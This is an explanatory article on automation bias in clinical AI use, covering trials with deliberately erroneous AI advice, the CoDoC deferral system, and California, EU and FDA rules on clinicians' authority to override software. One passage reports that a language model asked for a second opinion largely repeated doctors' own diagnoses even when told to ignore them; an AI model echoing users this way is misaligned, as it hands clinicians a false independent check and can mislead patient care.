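In an early randomised experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a deliberately biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the model's output did not remove the effect. Explanations may add little even when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain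 scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that led to the prediction. The second gain was not statistically significant.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how much experience protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

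*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

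If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the average loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so many doctors chose to read the advice that misled them. But neither group worked without AI, so part of the gap could come from one group lacking good advice that the other had. A doctor who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have missed that help.

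In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded doctors' answers before they saw the AI's, so both rates in the review rule can be calculated from the results. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. The researchers did not randomise anyone, and every doctor saw CORA's answer to every question.

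The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by accepting everything it proposed. The table applies the review rule to both experiments and counts any wrong final answer after correct advice as a rejection of that advice.

| Reviewers | AI errors corrected | Correct AI outputs rejected | Ratio | Ratio needed to beat the AI |
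|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Dratsch, very experienced | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Chanda, dermatology physicians | 34% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the AI's suggestions, and the simulated product they used was wrong 30% of the time. Including the first ten images, on which it made no mistakes, would raise the required ratio to 3.2, and these radiologists would fall short too. The dermatology physicians had a better ratio, but their AI was more accurate and so harder to improve on.

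Citations made CORA's advice more convincing, whether it was right or wrong. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they judged that at least one cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. Doctors who check the sources, as careful reviewers should, can therefore still end up with the wrong answer.

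### Rejecting correct advice

The same doctors lost more points by ignoring CORA than by trusting it too much. In 171 decisions, they began with a wrong answer while CORA's was right, and in 61 of those they did not adopt CORA's answer. They gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA only 17 times. These were exam questions, so the counts don't show which mistakes would have hurt patients more.

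Trials with real patients' cases show a similar loss. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources. One proposed explanation is that the doctors lacked practice in questioning a language model.

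The gap remains with newer models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes tests from 2026, randomised the order in which 101 American generalist physicians worked with and without GPT-5.4 on cases drawn from real requests for a specialist's opinion. Assistance improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out useful steps that the AI had suggested and still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI on average. Had they included the good suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI. Leaving out a necessary step also accounted for more than 80% of the AI systems' own severe errors, so a physician and an AI could each supply steps that the other left out.

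In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 40.0% of the time after a wrong suggestion from a decision support tool and 62.5% of the time after a correct one. At those rates, a tool that was right more than about 52% of the time would be more accurate alone than the clinicians using it. Their low accuracy after correct suggestions probably reflects the difficulty of the diagnosis as much as distrust of the tool, because a clinician can seriously consider a correct suggestion and still disagree.

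How much clinicians rely on AI seems to vary with the task and the person. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, reviewed short primary care cases. They reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images generally relied little on AI. Specialists judging images in their own field have a firm opinion to check the AI's output against, but someone reading a brief summary of an unfamiliar problem may not.

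The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust in an AI dropped sharply after they saw it make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected. Some cancer care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* said that colleagues resist effective algorithms because they want the right answer to come from their own knowledge. A hospital that only warns its staff against automation bias could make this resistance worse.

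### Skill loss after routine use

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour per participant, so they show how clinicians respond to AI now, not what years of using it would do to them. A doctor who rarely has to form an independent judgement may get worse at it, and a trainee may never learn. The review rule shows why a hospital could fail to notice. In the opening example, suppose that after three years the clinician corrects only 20% of the model's errors, but also challenges it less and wrongly overturns only 1% of its correct outputs. The pair's accuracy is then

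0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 91.1%

This is higher than the original 89.5%, although the clinician now catches half as many errors. The loss would become visible only when the software failed or the hospital began admitting patients unlike those in the model's training data.

To measure skill loss directly, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before they start using it and again some months later, and compare them with colleagues who worked without it throughout. Skill could also improve. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi triggered fewer red warnings as the weeks passed, which may mean they learned from the tool. A tool that comments on a clinician's own plan gives more practice than one that supplies the plan, so the effect on skill may depend on the tool's design and on how long people use it.

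### Software that decides when to ask a clinician

If clinicians improve on a model for only some patients, a hospital could try to send them just those patients. Researchers call this learning to defer. Google DeepMind (2023) presents its system CoDoC as a way to establish when an AI is more accurate than a clinician.

CoDoC works with a diagnostic model that it cannot inspect or change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint of an article in *Nature Medicine*, explain that CoDoC learns from the model's score for each past patient, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. For a new patient, it uses only the score. Typically, the software reports no disease if the score is very low and disease if it is very high. For scores in between, a clinician reads the image without AI.

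In words, the rule is to defer when clinicians have done better than the model on past patients with similar scores. To put this in a formula, take a score *z*. Let *s* be the share of all patients with the disease who have this score and whom the reader flags, and let *t* be the share of all patients without the disease who have this score and whom the reader clears. Each can be worked out for the clinician and for the AI. The advantage of asking the clinician is

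*A*(*z*) = *λ* × [*s*(clinician) − *s*(AI)] + (1 − *λ*) × [*t*(clinician) − *t*(AI)]

and the software defers when *A*(*z*) is above zero. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding disease counts relative to avoiding false alarms. Because few past patients have exactly the same score, CoDoC smooths the figures across neighbouring scores.

Suppose 10,000 women had mammograms and 100 had cancer. In one range of scores there were 500 women, 10 of them with cancer, and the AI cleared them all. Radiologists flagged 6 of the 10, and 20 of the 490 healthy women. With *λ* at 0.5,

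*A* = 0.5 × 6/100 − 0.5 × 20/9,900 = +0.029

so CoDoC would send such women to a radiologist. In a lower range there were 5,000 women, 2 with cancer. The AI again cleared everyone, and radiologists found 1 of the cancers but flagged 150 healthy women. *A* is now −0.003, so the AI's answer would stand and the cancer that a radiologist had found would go undetected. As with an alert threshold, the weight contains a value judgement: setting *λ* at 0.5 in this population treats one detected cancer as worth 99 false alarms.

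Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the stored mammograms of 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine each one and a further reader may settle disagreements. CoDoC, which deferred to that process when necessary, would have found about the same share of cancers while recalling 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. The average number of human readings per case would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. Although CoDoC had no information about anyone's age, it sent more women over 70 to human readers. The AI raised more false alarms in that age group.

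In a second test, on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI products but not on the other two, which were the most accurate. Even when the researchers trained it on the test images, it gained almost nothing over those two, because there was no range of scores in which asking a radiologist would have helped much. A hospital could check for such a range before it pays people to review a model's output.

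CoDoC's algorithm determines which images go to a radiologist. The radiologist has the final say on those, but nobody sees the others, so an ordinary override can't help a woman whose image is among them. The people who chose *λ*, the past cases and the model's own cut-off have the most influence over her result, and she is unlikely to know who they are.

These results come from simulations that pair the AI's scores with opinions radiologists had given years earlier while reading every image in the ordinary way. Radiologists who received only the uncertain third of the images might read them more carefully, or tire sooner without any easy ones. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies are necessary, especially where clinicians see the AI's opinion before forming their own.

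Keeping such a system up to date is also difficult. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that learning to defer generally requires everyone who might be given a case to give an opinion on every case in the training data, whereas a working team usually gives each case to one person. Once CoDoC was in use, radiologists would stop reading the images it assigned to the AI, so the hospital could no longer tell whether they would have done better than the AI. Having radiologists read a small random sample of those images would solve this, but would take some of their time.

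### Remedies that researchers have tested

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work among 70 American doctors. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other answered first and could then revise. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's diagnoses. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect care, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

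This may not count against answering first, because the AI in the trial scored 87% alone and nobody had planted errors in its advice. When advice is usually right, being swayed by it usually helps. Answering first is meant to protect people when the advice is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this protective effect in a randomised experiment, though with trainee teachers judging classroom scenarios. The protection is incomplete, since Chanda's doctors all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

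The trial also showed that a language model asked for a second opinion may repeat the doctor's own answers. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's views. A hospital that wants an independent opinion should withhold the doctor's answer until the software has produced its own.

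**Showing uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

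This is encouraging, because a general warning may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A rating for each case shows clinicians which advice to check. However, the ratings in the trial came from three other language models, which were unlikely to share an error that the researchers had inserted. Models may well share errors that occur naturally, and a green light would then make those errors more persuasive. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped.

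Doctors in Qazi's trial still followed bad AI advice after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but hospitals should not rely on a course alone. Practice with planted errors and immediate feedback might work better than lectures because clinicians would experience being misled.

In the English mammography data, the first reader alone found 62.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.8% of the other women. Two readers with arbitration found 67.6% and correctly cleared 96.1%. These readers worked without AI, so the figures show the value of a second reader but don't measure how well two readers would catch an AI's mistakes.

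The review rule suggests that the benefit would depend on how the two combine their opinions. We can illustrate this with two clinicians like the one in the opening example, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Who can overturn the AI | AI errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
| Either of two | 64% | 9.75% | 87.6% |
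| Only both together | 16% | 0.25% | 91.4% |

If either clinician can overturn the AI, adding a second reviewer makes the results worse. If both must agree to overturn it, the pair does better than the AI alone but misses 84% of its errors. Real reviewers are less independent than assumed here, especially if both have seen the same AI suggestion, so adding a second would probably change the results by less.

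### From written cases to a busy ward

Some parts of checking AI advice are easier in a written case than on a ward. The doctors in Everett's study spent 10 to 12 minutes on each case without interruption, and the text contained the history, examination and test results. The researchers had also encouraged them to challenge the AI. A nurse who gets an alert while giving medicines to six patients has less time to look for contrary evidence. Even useful advice takes time. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 planned better care but took longer to do it.

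In other ways, the ward offers more protection against wrong advice. Clinicians there can examine the patient, as the nurse Adam Hart did when he found the dialysis catheter that the sepsis protocol had not accounted for. They may also check more carefully when a mistake could kill a real patient than volunteers do with a fictional one. The frequency of errors differs too. Half of the cases in Qazi's experimental group had bad advice. Clinicians might become suspicious if they see three serious errors in an hour, but stop checking if they see only one in 200 recommendations.

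Most of the experiments also concern diagnosis rather than patient priority, where the benefit of review has to be calculated differently. A deterioration alert with a positive predictive value of 20% is wrong four times out of five, so almost any sensible review will make it more accurate. Whether that review helps overall depends on the harm from dismissing true alerts. If a ward regards catching one deterioration as worth nine false alerts, review helps when the share of false alerts that staff dismiss is more than 2.25 times the share of true alerts they dismiss. The model is usually right about patients without an alert, so reviewing all of them would take a great deal of time to find a few errors, and in practice nobody is asked to do it. Experiments in which every participant receives advice on every case cannot show how often staff miss a patient because no alert came.

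The experiments are strong evidence that having a clinician review the AI's advice does not ensure that anyone catches its errors. The size of the effect in one study does not reliably predict its size at another hospital, because it changes with the task, the error rate and the experience of the staff. A hospital can measure its own rates by asking clinicians, such as triage nurses in an emergency department, to record a judgement for a random sample of patients before the software shows its output, and then comparing the judgements and the output with what happened to the patients. The hospital would then know how many overrides it can realistically expect.

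## Laws and labour contracts on who has the final say

Clinicians can correct a wrong recommendation only if they are free to act against it. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a law meant to preserve that freedom, and vetoed AB 2575, a bill meant to protect clinicians who exercise it. The California Nurses Association, the union that protested against Kaiser's alerts in 2024, sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575.

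Suppose Teresa is an experienced nurse on a ward in Fresno where software ranks patients by their risk of deteriorating. It puts Hector at the top of her list and Mei near the bottom, but Mei looks worse to her, and she must decide whom to see first. If she follows the list and Mei dies, the family may ask why she ignored Mei's visible condition. If she goes to Mei and Hector dies, the hospital may ask why she ignored the software. AB 1979 deals with whether Teresa has a choice, while AB 2575 dealt with what could happen to her afterwards.

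### What AB 1979 requires

Before Newsom signed AB 1979, KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that it would require a doctor or nurse to have the final say in a patient's care. The law's wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is weaker. From 1 January 2027, when the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office must "take reasonable steps to ensure" that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

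The law defines such a system as AI whose output aids clinical decisions about "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". Because the definition includes timing, it covers a deterioration alert or a proposed triage level even if the software never suggests a diagnosis.

The law does not define reasonable steps. Teresa's hospital could probably meet the duty with a written policy that nurses may depart from the ranking, some training, and a way to record the reason. A rule that punished every departure would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether the hospital must give her time to form her own view before she reads the list. Without that time, being free to depart from the ranking may make little difference to what she does, since in experiments clinicians who could reject wrong advice often accepted it.

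The law also does not specify whose judgement counts. Nurses at one Californian hospital reportedly needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. A hospital with such a rule could argue that it complies because the doctor, a licensed provider, can override the alert. A nurse could answer that the law protects each provider's judgement "in their care of a patient", including hers. The phrase "acting within their scope of practice" supports the hospital's argument when the decision is about a drug that only a doctor can order, and the nurse's when it is about which patient to see first, since nurses routinely decide that without asking anyone.

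A separate part of the law bars health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. So if deciding which callers with chest pain can wait requires a licence, a clinic's receptionist could not rely on software to make that decision.

Appointment booking is exempt only to the extent that the task needs no licence. This limit matters to clinics that use software to sort online requests, as some English general practices may do. Offering a patient the next free slot would be exempt, but software that classes a patient reporting "a bit of indigestion" as able to wait nine days is arguably assessing the patient. The clinic would be safer if a nurse also read the request.

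### What the legislature took out

AB 1979 began as a near-ban. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March version, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the two April versions.

| Version | What a hospital or clinic would have had to do |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
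| 9 April | Not use AI to replace that judgement |
| Late April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July and the final law | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

The last change matters most because the late April version required somebody to exercise judgement each time, while the law requires only that somebody could have. A doctor who approves forty recommendations in four minutes without reading them might have breached the April version, but the hospital would probably comply with the law if the doctor was free to stop and think.

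The California Hospital Association fairly objected that the stricter wording, an obligation to "ensure" independent judgement, was "structurally unenforceable" because it made hospitals responsible for a judgement that clinicians make. It listed "a predictive deterioration score" among the tools the bill would cover. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, had argued that the 9 April version would prevent the use of such tools even under a doctor's direct supervision.

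The legislature also removed penalties. The late April version applied the enforcement rules for licensed facilities, under which wilful or repeated violations can bring a fine of up to $1,000, 180 days in jail, or both. It also treated any violation as unfair competition. The final law names only physicians as violators, and they answer to the state's medical boards. A licensing board can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and agencies keep their existing powers. Teresa's hospital therefore has a duty to preserve her judgement, but the law sets no new fine for a hospital that neglects this duty.

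These changes won over some opponents. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the board as neutral too. In August, the analysis still listed Epic and Kaiser Permanente as opponents, though Kaiser was willing to accept an amended bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

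### Bias duties under SB 503

A clinician who keeps her independent judgement still cannot tell from a ranked list whether the model underestimates some groups of patients. SB 503 makes developers of clinical decision support, and the organisations that use it, responsible for addressing that problem. Newsom signed the bill on the same day, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the developer and the hospital must both make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Biased impacts are worse access, quality of care or outcomes connected with characteristics such as race, sex or age. The developer must tell the hospital what the tool is for and what could go wrong. It must also supply documents covering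 the training data, how well those data represent different groups, tests of performance and bias, and how to monitor the tool. The hospital must then monitor the tool's effects and deal with the problems it finds.

A developer might meet the new duty and still use a badly chosen target variable. For example, a developer that tested only the cost forecasts of the American care-management score could have reported almost no bias. SB 503 rightly defines bias by its effect on access and care, but whether a developer has to question its target variable depends on what a regulator or court considers a reasonable effort.

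Small hospitals have too few patients to check each group themselves, so they will depend heavily on the developer's documents. Those documents should at least make it harder for a vendor to sell a score without explaining what it was built to predict.

### The vetoed protection for clinicians who override

AB 2575 would have added personal protection for clinicians. The bill changed substantially between April and September, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) and later texts show.

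| Provision | 9 April | Passed by the Assembly, 27 May | Vetoed, 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about each tool for staff | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same information for patients | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to staff that they may override | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on technology that replaces or limits professional judgement | Yes | No | No |
| Protection from retaliation for overriding or following a tool | Yes | Only if that was the sole reason | Only if that was the sole reason |
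| No defence that a worker's failure to override ends the defendant's liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The notice of the right to override had therefore been removed before the bill reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows that the 18 June version replaced automatic notices with a list of tools that staff could request. By the end of August the list had been dropped too. The remaining two parts were still contentious. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the bill failed in the Senate on 28 August, with 18 votes for and 10 against, three short of a majority of the 40 seats. The senators agreed to reconsider, and it passed before the session ended.

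The bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers risk being blamed when they follow bad advice. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said nurses "catch the errors that would otherwise reach the bedside."

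The threshold rule given earlier shows how fear of punishment could change what Teresa does. Suppose she regards missing a deterioration as nine times as bad as making a needless check. She should then check any patient whose risk is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. After a look at Hector's chart she puts his risk at 5%, whatever the software's score, so she should go to Mei. But if she expects the hospital to punish her should Hector deteriorate, and that prospect weighs on her as much as 40 needless checks, her cut-off becomes

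1 / (1 + 9 + 40) = 2%

and she goes to Hector first. The hospital has not forbidden her to use her judgement, but she acts against it all the same, and Mei waits.

Protection from retaliation would remove the 40, but removing it completely also has a drawback, because fear of discipline also deters a nurse who would skip Hector without opening his chart. Opponents focused on this risk. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter on behalf of hospitals, doctors, health plans and others, said the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review. It also said that hospitals could not correct a clinician's error through peer review or discipline without risking liability.

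"Unrestrained" overstates what the bill allowed. The June text protected a worker who used professional judgement within her scope of practice, but it left her duty to meet the standard of care unchanged. A hospital could still have disciplined Teresa for failing to examine a patient. But the letter was right that the override and the alleged poor care are hard to separate, because they are the same act. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) similarly worried that an earlier draft might shield employees from professional accountability and leave it all with the employer.

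According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner, who would have heard the complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

Amendments meant to answer the bill's critics had added the word "solely" in April, and it would also have been bad for nurses. A hospital that wanted to punish Teresa for an override could have added two late arrivals to the charge, so that the override was no longer the only reason. A later bill could make the test whether the override was a substantial reason for the punishment, and refer the clinical question to the nursing board, which already judges nurses' care.

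Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI triage in psychotherapy. He said its definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate tools.

Teresa has some protection even without AB 2575. California already bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, although a nurse who quietly goes to Mei first has not complained to anyone. SB 947, which Newsom did sign, covers employers' use of software to judge their staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes the signed bills as limits on how technology can terminate, override or monitor workers. From July 2027, an employer cannot dismiss or discipline someone based on software output alone. If Teresa's hospital used a program to rank nurses by how often they depart from the list, a manager would need other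 evidence, such as a review of the cases, before disciplining or dismissing her.

### Liability and the "moral crumple zone"

The other surviving part of AB 2575 concerned defences in lawsuits. Suppose Teresa follows the list, Mei dies, and the family sues the company that developed the software. Existing California law bars the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that Teresa's failure to override the list was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's mistake and the death. If the court agrees, the company owes nothing. AB 2575 would have ruled out that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system.

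The bill would not have made Teresa immune. It would have let defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If a jury was inclined to put 60% of the fault on the company, 30% on the hospital and 10% on Teresa, the company could have tried to persuade the jury that Teresa's share was 40%, but not that her share eliminated its own.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied Duke's sepsis nurses with Watkins, calls someone in Teresa's position a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator nearest to an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may have had very little control over what happened but can still take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed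 into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand an aircraft that the automation normally flew. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

AB 1979 on its own could make this worse. A hospital that has recorded Teresa's right to depart from the ranking can use that record to show that the decision was hers, even though she did not choose the target variable or the threshold and may have had a minute to decide. The governor signed one bill and vetoed the other, so California's nurses have a right to use their judgement but less protection than the union wanted when they do.

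The veto may matter less in court than it appears to. In ordinary negligence law, someone else's later mistake usually clears a defendant only if it was so unusual that the defendant could not have foreseen it. It's easy to foresee that a busy nurse will sometimes trust a ranking her hospital has told her to use, and the experiments on automation bias would help a family's lawyer prove it. Employers also normally pay for their employees' negligence, so a hospital gains little by blaming its own nurse. A software company gains more by blaming her, and a hospital might gain more by blaming a doctor, since many Californian doctors are not hospital employees.

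Even if the hospital paid all the damages, Teresa could still lose her job or face a complaint to the nursing board. A rule about defences in a lawsuit would not have prevented either.

Opponents said the bill would create "perverse liability incentives" and force providers to decide whether to keep using helpful tools. This concern is serious if the tools save lives, as Kaiser's alerts may do. But the bill did not make anyone liable without fault, so the family would still have had to prove that the company or hospital had been careless and that this had contributed to the death. A company that could not blame the nurse would also have a stronger reason to design a list whose mistakes are easier to notice. The California Medical Association opposed the bill along with the hospitals, although it would have protected doctors, among others, from blame. Many of the coalition's complaints were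 about disclosure duties that the legislature later removed.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Act lists software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the hospital. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

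California's AB 1979 applies only to the places that provide care, so it has no equivalent of the European duty on vendors. If a vendor sells a ranking that nurses cannot change, a Californian hospital has to work around it, whereas under the European rules the vendor should not have designed it that way. But AB 1979 covers any AI that informs the timing of care, and of these uses the European high-risk list names only emergency triage. A ward ranking like Teresa's would be high-risk in Europe only on other grounds, for example as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

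The European duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Some triage software could fall into both groups. AB 1979 will therefore have been in force for at least eleven months before a European hospital has to meet the oversight rules.

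In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides an earlier question, which is whether software needs review as a medical device before it reaches clinicians at all. Federal law exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
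3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explained how it applies these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. Under the fourth condition, the clinician's review is a reason for the agency not to do its own. If a company can show that Teresa is able to check why Hector is at the top of her list, the list may reach her without federal review. The exemption makes sense for a program that quotes a guideline and shows the blood result that triggered it. It is a poor fit for a risk score, which may combine dozens of measurements into one number that clinicians may have to respond to within minutes. Teresa can't work out from Hector's chart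 how the model arrived at 83.

The condition also assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will do so, and do it well. If they usually don't, the exemption lets through tools that neither the FDA nor the clinician has properly checked. A hospital's own committee is then the last body that might test the tool before it affects patients.

The Advanced Medical Technology Association, the device makers' trade body, argued against the April version of AB 1979 partly on the ground that the FDA already oversees many of the tools the bill would cover. The agency has at least looked at whether those tools are safe and effective for their intended use, but a California nurse's employer and the state decide whether she may act against their output.

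### What nurses can win by bargaining

Nurses have also raised the issue directly with their employers. KALW reported that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI the same week AB 1979 was awaiting Newsom's signature. In New York City, some of the nurses who went on strike in January 2026 won safeguards on AI in their new contracts.

A contract can provide some of what AB 2575 would have provided. Union contracts in American hospitals commonly require the employer to have a good reason to discipline someone, and send disputes to an outside arbitrator. Teresa's union could negotiate a clause under which departing from a recommendation in good faith is not a reason for discipline. It could also ask for notice before the hospital introduces a tool or changes its threshold, and for seats for nurses on the committee that approves the tool. Like the Labor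 Commissioner, an arbitrator is not a doctor, but each side can bring clinical witnesses, and the two sides can choose an arbitrator who knows hospitals.

A contract has limits that a law does not. It protects only the nurses it covers, and the union has to win the clause again when the contract expires, perhaps in exchange for pay. The software company is not a party to the contract, so the clause cannot stop it from blaming Teresa in court. The clause may not help patients either, because the union's job is to represent its members. If it protected careless overrides as firmly as careful ones, it would benefit the nurse at Hector's expense.

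The unions' main evidence that nurses need such clauses is the 2024 National Nurses United survey, in which 40% of respondents said they could not override predictions. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but nurses who were angry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

The answers are also hard to interpret. A nurse might say she cannot override a prediction because the software has no button for changing the score, which may be harmless if she can ignore the score and treat the patient as she thinks best. She might also mean that hospital policy requires a doctor's approval, which AB 1979 might cover, or that she fears what her manager would do, which was the subject of AB 2575. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of nurses about the last time they disagreed with an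 alert, what they did, and what happened to them afterwards. Still, the figure suggests that many nurses believe they lack a power that hospitals say they have.

Hospitals insist that clinicians have the final say. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that licensed professionals "retain full decision-making authority at all times". In its letter against AB 2575, the coalition says much the same and adds that hospitals do not use AI to make care decisions. If clinicians already have full authority, a promise not to punish good-faith overrides should change little for hospitals. Hospitals object, with good reason, that authority to decide has to come with review afterwards. Doctors in experiments lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and a hospital that never reviews its overrides can't find out whether its own staff do the same.

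The two sides might agree on a clause that distinguishes disagreement from neglect. Teresa could go to Mei first without asking anyone, provided she looked at Hector's chart and wrote a one-line reason. Each month, a small group of nurses and doctors, without her manager, would read a sample of these notes alongside the patients' outcomes. The hospital could discipline her for not looking at Hector's chart, but not for wrongly judging that Mei was in more danger.
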